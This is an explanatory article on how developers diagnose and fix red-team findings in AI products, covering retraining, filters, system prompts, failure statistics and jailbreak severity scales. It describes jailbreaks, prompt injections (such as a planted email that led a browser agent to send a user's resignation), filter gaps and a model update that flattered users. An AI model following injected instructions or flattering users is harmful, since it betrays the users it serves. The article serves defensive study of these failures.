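# Choosing between retraining, filters and prompt changes after a red-team finding

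## What a red-team finding is, and where it can be fixed

Red teaming means deliberately attacking an AI model or product to find its faults before they do harm. The attackers, whether people or programs, are the red team, and the people who receive the results and defend the system are the blue team. The practice began in the military and came to AI through computer security. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that in AI it has narrowed to finding flaws in individual models, with too little attention to the software and users around them. This matters for repairs because the best fix for a fault in a model's answer may lie outside the model.

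A finding is a reproducible way the system fails. It covers all close variants of the prompt that exposed it. The developer can respond by retraining the model, putting filters around it, changing its instructions, withdrawing it, or accepting the risk.

The people who find a fault are often not the ones who fix it. Microsoft's red team had examined more than 100 generative AI products by October 2024. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team only identifies risks, and the product teams build the remedies. The interview study *Organization Matters* (2025) describes red teaming as "the last pass", which starts when development is mostly over, so a finding may force expensive rework. The team responsible for the fix then has a motive to prefer one that leaves the finished product unchanged.

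### An invented finding

Suppose a shop that sells cleaning products runs a support assistant on its website. Testers ask it, in many wordings, how to remove a stubborn stain. In 3 of 200 attempts, it recommends combining two products that together give off a toxic gas. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the unwanted behaviour, is 1.5 percent, even though a user could get this advice without attacking the assistant. Bullwinkel and colleagues think the same harmful output is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident than when someone tries to extract it.

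They also point out that one bad answer doesn't show how often the same prompt would fail again, why it failed, or which other wordings would cause the same failure. A conventional software flaw, by contrast, can usually be reproduced and explained. Here, a patch that fixes the three recorded prompts may still let other wordings cause the failure.

If a user had to coax the same advice out of the assistant with a prompt built to get past its safeguards, that would be a jailbreak. If the assistant picked up the advice from instructions planted in a product review, that would be a prompt injection. Anthropic's developer guide *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* distinguishes the two by whether the user is the adversary, as in a jailbreak, or the victim, as in an injection through outside material.

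### The path of a request

A customer's question passes through several points where someone can intervene. The times in the table are rough and exclude the testing a careful developer does first.

| Point | Possible fix | Who can usually make it | Time to take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt: standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message | Add or reword an instruction | The company that runs the product | Minutes to hours |
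| Input filter: a separate program that checks the request | Add a rule, move the blocking threshold, retrain the filter | The company that runs the product, or the model's host | Hours for a rule, days or weeks for retraining |
| Model | Change the weights, the numbers that training sets | Whoever holds the weights and can train them | Days for a small fine-tune, weeks or months for anything larger |
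| Output filter: a similar check on the answer | As for the input filter | As for the input filter | As for the input filter |
| Tools and permissions | Remove a tool, narrow its access, ask the user to confirm | The company that runs the product | Minutes to days |
| Monitoring | Warn or ban accounts, pass new cases to the blue team | Whoever keeps the logs | Hours to weeks, and only after the answer has gone out |

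The shop could add a line to its system prompt tonight, telling the assistant never to suggest combining products. This would leave the weights unchanged and give the model one more piece of text that it usually follows. The effect of such a line varies a great deal. *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Abdulkadir, 2025) tested four safety reminders in the system prompt of Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Of 50 known jailbreak prompts, 98 percent succeeded without the reminders and 96 percent with them. On 50 harmless questions, which are closer to the shop's case, the share of answers that a classifier marked as harmful fell from 42 to 32 percent, a difference too small to trust on so few prompts. Newer models follow their instructions better, so the experiment shows that reminders can do little but doesn't estimate their effect today.

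A filter can check either the user's input or the model's output. It is usually a classifier, a smaller model whose only job is to sort text into acceptable and harmful. In the shop's case, the question is innocent and only the answer is dangerous. An input filter would either let the question through or block many ordinary customers asking about stains, each a false positive. An output filter can check the bad recommendation itself. The shop can also set up a basic version quickly, because Anthropic's guide describes a screen that needs no training, in which a cheap general model gets each text along with a yes-or-no question about it. A model's host can do more. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that, on detecting a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, add instructions to the system prompt mid-conversation or, in a narrow set of cases, stop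 the answer altogether.

Some findings are flaws in the software around the model, which neither a better filter nor a better model would fix. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a video-processing service with an outdated component that let an attacker reach internal systems. The service's developers updated the component and isolated it from the network. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a mixed case. Testers at CAISI, the American government's centre for AI standards, found two software vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. By combining them with an attack that hijacked the agent, the testers could take over the computer in that session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day.

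Permissions also affect how much harm a fault can do. An assistant that can place orders might ship both products to the customer, rather than only giving bad advice. Anthropic's guide therefore recommends giving the model access only to the secrets and actions its task requires.

Monitoring comes last and works best against people who keep trying. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) spent the summer of 2025 searching OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse for universal jailbreaks, which unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour. OpenAI reports the institute's view that, by the end, building one set off so many warnings that an ordinary attacker would probably have lost their account before finishing. OpenAI had switched off account bans for the testers. Monitoring doesn't help the shop much, because its customers have done nothing wrong and there is nobody to ban. The shop can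 only use the logs to track how often the bad advice recurs.

Developers seldom rely on a single point. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in its second update, describes them as adopting defence in depth, which means using several safeguards so that an attack must defeat all of them. If an output filter caught nine in ten of the shop's dangerous answers, the rate would fall from 3 in 200 to 3 in 2,000. But an attacker who can keep trying will look for the answers the filter misses. According to the same update, sophisticated attackers succeed about half the time when they have ten attempts.

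### Rollback, withdrawal and accepting the risk

Three options leave the safeguards as they are. One is a rollback, which returns the product to an earlier version of the model. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night the company changed the system prompt to soften the effect. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. These quick fixes gave OpenAI time to work on training methods and further guardrails, as *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had announced. But a rollback only helps if the older version lacks the fault, and the shop would have to run its 200 questions on that version to check.

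Withdrawal can be as small as switching off one feature. Before launching a tool that let Claude operate a computer, Anthropic gave itself the option of disabling the tool for accounts that showed signs of misuse. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a larger case, in which the company held back parts of a model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened protections against cyberattacks. The shop could take its assistant offline in minutes, but it would then have no assistant.

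Residual risk is the risk that remains after a fix, and somebody has to decide whether to accept it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which deals with catastrophic harms such as a single incident with more than 50 deaths, requires a written justification that includes the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold. If the residual risk is too high, the company does not deploy the model without further measures. A shop needs nothing so elaborate, but it takes little effort to write down why a risk is tolerable and what would change that. A 1.5 percent chance of toxic gas is much harder to accept than the same chance of a rude limerick, and severity scales are used to judge such differences.

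### Four sizes of retraining

"Retraining" can refer to jobs of very different sizes. Developers first make a base model by training it on a very large amount of text. They then do post-training, which OpenAI describes as having two stages. In the first, the model learns from examples of ideal answers. In the second, called reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, reward signals score them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

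The smallest retraining job is a fine-tune, a short further training run on a limited set of examples. For the shop, this might be a few hundred questions about stains, each with a safe answer.

Reinforcement learning on attacks is a larger undertaking. The developer trains the model against a stream of hostile inputs and rewards it for resisting them while still completing its task. In December 2025 an automated attacker at OpenAI found a new class of prompt injections against the agent in Atlas, the company's web browser. In one demonstration, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI responded by giving all Atlas users a retrained model and strengthening the safeguards around it (*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, 2025). It has since scaled up the method,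 using as much computing power for the attacker in *GPT‑Red* (2026) as for some of its largest post-training runs. An early version of that attacker discovered a type of injection that worked more than 95 percent of the time on GPT‑5.1. The same type works less than 10 percent of the time on GPT‑5.6 Sol, which OpenAI trained against GPT‑Red's attacks.

A developer can also repeat all of post-training. OpenAI did this for each of the five major updates it gave GPT‑4o in the model's first year, and the same process produced the flattering version. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. Its early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Repeating post-training can therefore fix one fault and introduce another, and the standard tests before release did not catch the flattery.

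Nobody trains a new base model to fix a single finding, but findings accumulate, and developers leave some for the next model. In OpenAI's own jailbreak tests for cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT‑5.6 Sol.

### Who can choose what

Using all of these fixes requires access to every part of the system, which the shop almost certainly lacks. Most companies with an AI product rent a hosted model, sending each request to the developer's servers and getting an answer back. They control their system prompt, their filters, and the tools they connect. They usually cannot change the weights, though some providers sell limited fine-tuning. Abdulkadir adds that even teams with their own model may be unable to retrain it because of internal rules or a lack of infrastructure. If the fault is in the model itself, a company that rents it can report the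 fault, work around it, or switch to another model.

The developer of a hosted model has every option in the table, and a change on its servers reaches all customers at once. A developer that has published its weights has much less control, because anyone can download the model, run it privately and fine-tune it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card*, for its open-weight models, acknowledges that after release a determined attacker can train away the refusals, and that OpenAI can neither add protections nor revoke access. The developer can publish a corrected version, but the old copies keep working. It also cannot make anyone run a filter, so the only protection that comes with each copy is what the model learned in training.

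The shop could run an open-weight model on its own servers. It would then have unusual freedom in choosing a fix, because it would control both the weights and the filters. It would also have to build every safeguard itself, since no host would screen requests or watch for misuse.

A new instruction and an output filter could be live by the evening, but the model would still be prone to giving the same advice, and any wording that got past the filter could bring it out. Retraining changes the behaviour itself, but it takes longer and might make the assistant worse at something else, or unwilling to discuss stains at all. One proposal is to combine a small fine-tune, which would make the bad answer rarer, with a better filter to catch what remains. Whether that protects more than either measure alone depends on how wide a range of prompts each one works on, and on whether the two fail on the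 same prompts.

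## Confirming the finding and locating its cause

The shop knows from three bad answers in 200 that something is wrong, but it doesn't know why. If it starts on a fix before finding the cause, it might pay for retraining when the problem was one badly worded instruction.

### Reproducing the failure

The first step is to reproduce the failure on the product that customers use. Testers often work with the bare model, without the product's system prompt, filters and tools, any of which can prevent or cause a failure. Whoever repeats the test should record the model version, the system prompt, the active filters and tools, and settings such as temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word.

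These details are easy to get wrong. Gray Swan, a security company that attacks models on their developers' behalf, labelled some runs against Claude models "without thinking", meaning without reasoning before answering. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that a changed default had left thinking switched on. The test can change too. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reports that Gray Swan's prompt injections succeeded against Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0 percent of the time. Anthropic's card, five weeks later, gives 4.8 percent for the same model. In between, the set of attacks had grown and Anthropic had begun to require its general blocking filters during outside tests. A reader who didn't know about these changes would conclude that the model had got worse.

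*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a testing platform that stores each finding with the prompt, the answer, the attack strategy, a score for how fully the model complied, and a link to the whole conversation. For a finding in a product, the record also needs the system prompt and the filter settings.

Somebody must then check that the reported failure is real. Trajectory Labs, a testing firm, sent Fable 5.1 more than 6,500 requests in search of working cyberattacks and reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and classed one as permitted security work. The other ten consisted of requests that its policy allowed individually, so a filter that judges each request alone would have had no reason to block them. Six of those ten sessions produced no working attack, and the other four produced one only with help from a second, weaker model.

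Automatic marking can mislead even more. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight kinds of attack on three small open models. One kind succeeded 96.0 percent of the time when every answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7 percent of the time when a larger model judged whether the answer gave specific and convincing help. On one of the models, 31 of 50 answers only restated the request in English. The shop could make the same mistake by searching its answers for the names of the two products, since that would also count every answer that warned against combining them.

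### How many tries are enough

If an attack works with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k and works at least once in k tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. An attack that works 0.1 percent of the time has about a 63 percent chance of working at least once in 1,000 tries.

The same formula explains why developers sometimes can't reproduce a real finding. At the shop's rate of 1.5 percent, an engineer who asks 20 times has only a 26 percent chance of seeing the bad advice, and might close the report if it doesn't appear.

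If n tries produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95 percent confidence. This upper bound is the rate p at which a clean run would have a 5 percent chance, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. After 200 clean answers, the bound is 1.5 percent, the same rate the testers originally found. To show that the rate is below 0.1 percent, the shop would need about 3,000 clean answers, and the same holds when it retests after a fix. Its original estimate is also imprecise, because 3 failures in 200 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.3 to 4.3 percent.

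Real attempts are seldom alike, however. In the figures that Schneier quotes, a single prompt injection succeeded against GPT‑5.6 Sol 3.1 percent of the time. The formula then predicts a 38 percent chance of success within 15 attempts, but the measured figure was 20.0 percent. A gap like this would appear if some scenarios were easy to attack and others very hard, since extra attempts add little in either case. The shop's average could hide a similar split. If one wording in ten failed 15 percent of the time and the rest never failed, the average would still be 1.5 percent, but a customer who used the bad wording would face ten times that risk. So it is worth counting failures separately for each wording.

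### What a single answer hides

In many safety tests, the model gets each prompt only once. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, 20 times each, at different temperatures and with different random starting points. For 18 to 28 percent of the prompts, depending on the model, the outcome varied between refusal, partial help and full help. Even at temperature zero, where a model should always pick its most likely next word, 5 to 12 percent of prompts gave mixed results, partly because the judge scoring the answers was inconsistent. For one of the models, the verdict from a single answer matched the verdict from the full set of answers 92.5 percent of the time. Larsen recommends ten answers per prompt when a test mixes temperatures. Ten answers are enough to learn what a model usually does, but if a fault appears in 1.5 percent of answers,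 a set of ten would reveal it only 14 percent of the time.

Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026), in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, looked for rare unsafe answers by sampling many answers to each harmful prompt without changing the prompt. They tested four open models on 100 prompts from each of four benchmarks. On average, 45 percent of prompts produced at least one unsafe answer in 16 samples, and 70 percent did in 64. With 1,024 samples, the figure was between 73 and 100 percent, depending on the model and benchmark. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 looked safest at first, but its figure on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, rose from 9 percent with 16 samples to 73 percent with 1,024.

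Safety training had made unsafe answers rare in these models without removing them. Hajra and colleagues also found that unsafe answers tend to resemble one another in meaning and to differ from refusals. They used this to speed up the search by having the model start 1,024 answers and complete only the most varied and plausible ones. With 64 completed answers, the method found an unsafe answer for 96 percent of prompts on average, using 8 to 29 percent of the computing time of the full search. The method as tested needs access to the model's internal states, which a company that rents its model doesn't have.

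Checking a single answer per prompt is even less informative when the prompt contains an attack. On Qwen3‑32B, 64 ordinary answers per prompt included at least one unsafe answer for 15 percent of AdvBench prompts. With a known attack added to each prompt, that figure rose to 99 percent, but the single most likely answer was unsafe for only 64 percent. A developer who tried to reproduce the attack by checking only that answer would have wrongly cleared about a third of the prompts.

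These percentages depend heavily on the judge and the settings. Nguyen and colleagues also tested the small Llama 2 model on AdvBench requests, without any attack. With one answer per request, none counted as a success. With 100 answers per request, the success rate was 100 percent by the refusal-phrase count, 50 percent according to the larger model, and about 42 percent in an informal check by hand. Hajra and colleagues had measured 18 percent with 64 answers. Both studies used small models, most of them old, so their rates are weak evidence about current products, but in both studies the success rate rose with repeated sampling.

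If a thousand customers each ask the shop's assistant the question once, it will give as many answers as if one person had asked a thousand times. At the measured rate, about 15 of those customers will get the dangerous answer.

### Variants and groups

To see how far the finding extends, the shop can try close variants, changing one thing at a time, such as the stain, the surface, the language or the length of the conversation before the question. If all the failures involve bathroom tiles, they are probably one finding. A bad answer that came from the model and another that came from instructions in a product review are two findings, even if the answers are identical.

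Bullwinkel and colleagues describe every finding at Microsoft under five headings: the system under test, the actor the testers imitate, the tactics and techniques they use, the weakness that allows the failure, and the impact. The actor can be an ordinary user. For the shop, the system is the website assistant, the actor is a customer with a stain, the technique is simply asking, and the impact is toxic gas. The weakness stays blank until someone diagnoses it. Findings are best grouped by weakness, because failures with the same weakness can share a fix.

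Two of Microsoft's cases show how variation and repetition help. In one, a model that reads both text and images usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities, but often complied when the request was in an image. The team attributed the weakness to insufficient safety training. In the other, testers looked for gender bias in an image generator, using prompts that mentioned a secretary or a boss without specifying their sex. One picture of a male boss would not have established bias, so they generated 50 images per prompt and labelled the people by hand.

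A varied collection of failures is also useful if the developer later retrains. Hajra and colleagues fine-tuned a model on unsafe answers paired with refusals. Before this training, 75 percent of prompts produced at least one unsafe answer in 64 attempts. Training on ordinary samples of unsafe answers cut this to 36 percent, and training on more varied samples cut it to 24 percent.

### From cause to fix

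To find the cause, the developer changes one part of the system and repeats the test.

| Suspected cause | Diagnostic test | Result that supports it | Fix to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty instruction | Remove the system prompt, then restore it line by line | Failures stop, and return with one line | Reword that line |
| Gap in filter coverage | Run the attack with the filter off and on, and read the filter's scores | The filter scores the failures as harmless | Extend or retrain the filter |
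| Excessive tool permissions | Replace the tool with a dummy that only records requests | The model requests an action that the task never needed | Remove or narrow the tool |
| Missing training data | Try neighbouring topics, languages and formats | Failures stay within one area | Fine-tune on that area |
| General disposition of the model | Try unrelated topics without the system prompt | The same behaviour appears throughout | Retrain more broadly, with a filter in the meantime |

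Small samples can make these comparisons misleading. Suppose the shop sees three failures in 200 questions with its system prompt and none in 200 without it. This is weak evidence against the prompt, because even if the prompt made no difference, three failures would all fall on the same side one time in four. If the shop instead asks 2,000 questions each way and counts 31 failures with the prompt and 29 without, the prompt is probably not to blame.

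Removing the system prompt can also make a model's answers more harmful, which means the prompt has been compensating for a fault in the model. Fable 5.1 gave harmless answers to 94.67 percent of harmful requests without a system prompt and to 99.53 percent with the one used on Anthropic's website. Anthropic traced most of the model's shortfall against Opus 5 to questions about illegal drugs, which the model tended to refuse before giving related practical detail. Anthropic had earlier handled several weaknesses in Claude Fable 5 largely through the website's system prompt and planned to correct them when training later models.

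For filters, which attacks still get through matters more than how many are blocked. Gray Swan gave an automated attacker 200 attempts against Fable 5.1 at each of 40 coding tasks. Turning on the prompt-injection filter cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 9.26 percent to 2.05 percent. The attacker still succeeded at least once in 18 tasks, down from 31 without the filter, and the developer should look for gaps in those 18. Some gaps are deliberate, because a wider safety margin, as Anthropic calls it, also blocks more harmless requests.

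Permissions are harder to isolate. VentureBeat reports that prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but that 17.8 percent of single attempts succeeded when the model operated a graphical interface. The environment matters, but these two settings differ in more than permissions. Measuring how much the tool contributes would require a test that changes only the tool.

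The last two causes lie in the model. Only the developer can search the training data directly, as Anthropic did when it traced a fault in Claude Opus 4 to data it had accidentally left out. Others must infer the cause from the pattern of failures. Microsoft's image case looks like a gap in training, since the model already refused the same kind of request in text. By contrast, Anthropic's reviewers found that Fable 5.1 sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier in the conversation. This happened across several policy areas, so training on examples from one topic would be unlikely to fix it.

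The shop could ask its assistant directly whether the two products are safe to combine. If the assistant correctly warns against it, the model contains the relevant information but doesn't use it when answering questions about stains. If the assistant also handles other household hazards well, the fault is narrow, and a small fine-tune has a good chance of fixing it.

### Repeated rounds of breaking and fixing

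A finding can have more than one cause, and Bullwinkel and colleagues note that a single weakness may need more than one fix. They recommend break-fix cycles, in which testers attack, developers make repairs, and testers attack again. Microsoft used these cycles in the safety training of its Phi‑3 models. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't expect the cycles to end attacks, citing theoretical work showing that if a model has any chance of producing an output, some sufficiently long prompt will elicit it. The practical aim is to make an attack cost more than the attacker could gain from it. Because repairs can introduce new risks, they suggest that continuous work by attackers and defenders together may achieve more than a single round.

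## Judging severity

Once the shop knows that its finding is real, it has to decide how much the finding matters. Severity is how much harm a finding could do in the world, given what it enables, how widely and how easily. People often confuse it with how often an attack works, how bad the answer would look in a newspaper, or how soon somebody has to act. These invented findings show how far the four can diverge:

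| Finding | Success rate | Embarrassment | Severity | Urgency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant writes a rude poem about the shop's owner | 60% | High | Low | Low |
| The assistant reveals its system prompt | 90% | Slight | Almost none | Low |
| The assistant recommends a mixture that gives off toxic gas | 1.5% | Slight, until somebody falls ill | High | High |
| A prototype that only staff can open makes the same recommendation | 1.5% | None yet | High | Low until launch |

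The success rate is the easiest of these to measure, so it often stands in for severity. In *SceneJailEval*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) criticise the usual jailbreak tests for labelling each answer yes or no without measuring how much harm it could do. *The Jailbreak Tax* tested eight jailbreaks on harmless subjects with checkable answers, such as biology and mathematics. All eight got past the guardrails of models trained to refuse mathematics questions, but accuracy dropped by as much as 92 percent. A jailbreak can therefore succeed almost every time and still give the attacker mostly wrong answers.

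The same caution applies to current league tables. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists the chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons will succeed. In November 2026, the chance was 1.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT‑6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Astra is harder to break, but these percentages don't measure whether the answers would help a competent chemist more than a textbook would.

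A fault's urgency can change with circumstances even when the fault itself doesn't. If the shop opened its prototype to customers, the dangerous recommendation would immediately become urgent. *Severity rubric*, a guide to rating threats to software, leaves likelihood out of severity because likelihood varies with where the software runs. It ranks threats by the damage they would do if nothing stopped them. Developers who rate jailbreaks have so far preferred to combine damage and likelihood.

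### A draft scale for hacking jailbreaks

In July 2026, after a dispute with the US government over a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It covers only jailbreaks that get a model to help with hacking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* names Amazon, Microsoft and Google among the partners in the work. They want a shared standard so they can sort new findings, release capable models more safely, and describe risks to governments in consistent terms.

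The scale has four axes. The descriptions of low and high scores below combine Anthropic's draft with the wording of its first outline, which Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reproduces.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Weaker models or ordinary tools can do the same | The output greatly speeds up even experts |
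| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | A single vulnerability, which scores 0 | Many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How little work it takes to turn the known technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, or success within a try or two |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter who keeps it confidential | Already public |

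Capability gain depends on whether the output helps people who already know how to hack, while ease of weaponization depends on how good the attacker must be at prompting a model. A technique that takes an expert prompter a week could still produce something no hacker could have made without the model.

Severity also depends on the quality of the output. If a jailbreak produces twenty supposed flaws and only two are real, the attacker needs enough expertise to tell them apart, so Anthropic rates the capability gain lower. The accuracy losses reported in *The Jailbreak Tax* would reduce a score in the same way.

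A rater then works through these steps:

1. Score the capability gain, which can reach 4. If it is 0, stop and classify the finding as CJS-0.
2. Score the other three axes and add up all four scores.
3. Convert the sum into a band: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each band to be several times more serious than the one below.
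4. Consider whether the rubric underestimates the danger. Judgement may raise the band but never lower it.

Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise a jailbreak's severity band. The jailbreak may have produced something dangerous in itself, such as a new and critical flaw in widely used software. It may combine with other open findings into something worse. Or there may be no near-term fix, because the jailbreak exploits a basic ability of the model. Given this last reason, a jailbreak that a filter can stop this week may rate lower than one that gives an attacker the same help but needs months of work to fix.

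Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives an example from each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many hacking tasks rates CJS-4. A demonstration of SQL injection, a standard way of attacking databases, rates CJS-0 when it comes from common tutorials. Mitchell also reports an intermediate discoverability level for techniques that an ordinary red team could find with normal effort.

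### Log4Shell, then and now

Anthropic's main example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. The flaw became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines a model that finds it only when jailbroken, and rates the severity of that jailbreak at different dates.

The model finds Log4Shell in all three versions, but the tools available to everyone else differ. In two of them, the date is December 2021 and no other tool or model can find the flaw, so the capability gain is large and the rater goes on to score the other axes. In the third, a present-day model finds it after a jailbreak. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is 0, the rater stops scoring, and the finding is CJS-0.

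*Worked Examples* records that Log4Shell itself scores 10.0 out of 10 in CVSS, the standard scoring system for software flaws. This doesn't conflict with the much lower CJS rating, which measures the severity of the jailbreak rather than the flaw. A server that still runs the old software is highly vulnerable, but an attacker gains nothing by getting a chatbot to point out the flaw.

Anthropic measures how much capability a model adds beyond existing tools because defenders also use these models to find flaws. If many available models can find a given flaw, Anthropic thinks it is better for its own model to find it too, so that somebody can fix it. Blocking the request would barely hinder attackers but would deprive defenders of help.

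### What CVSS taught software security

Anthropic modeled the scale on CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, whose scores run from 0 to 10. According to ProperSky's *What the 10 Means on a CVSS Score*, a flaw's severity is low up to 3.9, medium up to 6.9, high up to 8.9 and critical from 9.0. Most people quote the base score, which *Quick Reference Cheatsheet* describes as a worst-case estimate. Two further layers refine it, one for what attackers are actually doing and one for where the software runs.

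Many organisations never used more than the CVSS base score. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter on software security, reports that the US government used it for years to set repair deadlines, and cites research in which prioritising flaws by CVSS severity alone did no better than picking them at random. The government's cybersecurity agency has since replaced those deadlines with a decision method that takes other factors into account. Another system, EPSS, estimates the probability that somebody will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, organisations that use EPSS can cover the same risk with an eighth of the repair work.

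The most obvious gap in jailbreak severity ratings is the deployment context. Resilient Cyber contrasts a customer-service chatbot with a model that can change a company's live systems on its own. The same jailbreak could work on both, but it could do far more damage with the second. CJS rates the technique, so a company that rents the model has to assess the risk in its own deployment. Resilient Cyber expects that most companies won't do this, as happened with CVSS.

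The *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)*, from the AI security company 0DIN, also takes inspiration from CVSS, but it is meant to rank jailbreaks by how well they work across different models, topics and scenarios. Thal (2026), in *JEF Framework Expansion*, explains that separate modules give each output a fidelity score from 0 to 100, based on how much prohibited content it contains, and that these scores feed into an overall score from 0 to 10. The modules cover topics including illicit drugs, chemical and biological threats, genetic manipulation and copyright infringement.

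Fidelity is easier to measure consistently than capability gain, because the rater only has to examine the answer and needn't know what else is available. But a model that recites most of a copyrighted chapter could get the same fidelity score as one that gives most of the instructions for a weapon. And if those instructions are in every library, the fidelity score stays high, while the score on Anthropic's scale would drop to zero. 0DIN's score suits a bounty programme that must rank many techniques, but it is a poor guide to how much damage any of them could do.

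In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a CVSS-style rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) lists the system's criteria as capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of Anthropic's axes. Having an industry body as the sponsor, rather than a single company with its partners, could help developers agree on one scale, though the Forum consists of companies whose models the scale would rate.

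### Problems with the arithmetic

The scores on each axis are ordinal, so they rank findings but don't measure the distance between them. A 4 is worse than a 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. Adding the scores needs some justification.

Adding the scores can be justified if every point, on any axis, multiplies the risk by the same factor k. With scores a, b, c and d, the risk is then proportional to k^(a+b+c+d), so the sum tracks the logarithm of the risk. This fits Anthropic's description of the levels as "logarithmic in spirit". But the step from a confidential technique to one that a good red team could find would then have to raise the risk as much as a step towards expert-level output, and there is no obvious reason why it should.

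If all four axes run from 0 to 4, two very different jailbreaks can get the same total. In an invented example, one gives expert-level help (4) against a single vulnerability (0), takes considerable skill to use (1), and is known to one trusted tester (0). The other gives slight help (1) with a few tasks (1), takes the same skill (1), and is within reach of a competent red team (2). Both add up to 5 and fall in the same band, although an intelligence service would probably care only about the expert-level one. A rater can raise that jailbreak's band, but the band then depends on the rater's judgement instead of the sum.

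The stop at zero corrects another problem with adding scores. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new isn't dangerous, however public and easy it is, but without the stop it would get points for both. The drawback is a sudden drop at the bottom of the scale. On the same assumption about the axes, a jailbreak with full marks for breadth, ease and discoverability has 13 points if its capability gain is 1, but is rated informational if the gain is 0. The choice between 0 and 1 is therefore the most consequential decision in the scoring, and it also depends the most on the rater's opinion.

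Version 4 of CVSS shows a way to rely less on addition. CERT/CC's *CVSS v4 Equivalence Set EQ4*, which covers damage to systems beyond the one attacked, sorts combinations of ratings into three levels. A threat to human safety puts the flaw in the top level, whatever the other ratings are. Without such a threat, one high rating is enough for the middle level. A jailbreak scale could have a similar rule that expert-level help never rates below CJS-3.

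### Uncertain gains and a moving baseline

To score capability gain, a rater has to know what attackers could do without the jailbreak, which even specialists find hard to judge. Booz Allen, a consultancy, tested 18 models on breaking into a live network. As Constantin (2026) reports in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*, only Anthropic's Claude Mythos completed the attack. Then a cheap harness, software that guides a model through a task and connects it to tools, closed the gap between Mythos and the other models. A rater who had compared only the bare models would have thought a jailbreak of Mythos gave attackers a capability they couldn't get elsewhere. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) concludes that testing models in isolation understates the risk, and that the model, harness and tools need to be measured together.

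A single model's gain can also differ between tasks. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Ho (2026) reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview and found a real jump in its ability to exploit flaws, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. A jailbreak that unlocked both abilities would be hard to place on a scale from 0 to 4, and honest raters could easily differ by a point or two.

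Ease can be measured more directly. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the testing organisation FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each of four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimates range from $58 to more than $14,000. Unlike points, dollar estimates can show that one model costs a hundred times as much to break as another. They could replace the score for ease, but not the one for capability gain, because they don't measure what the attacker gets for the money.

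Even a perfect measurement would go out of date, as the Log4Shell example shows. This becomes dangerous when several developers measure against each other's products. Suppose one company releases a model that helps with a certain kind of attack. A jailbreak that gets the same help from a competitor's model now adds nothing, so its score falls to zero and the competitor has less reason to fix it. After a few such releases, the total risk could be much higher even though nobody ever recorded a severe finding.

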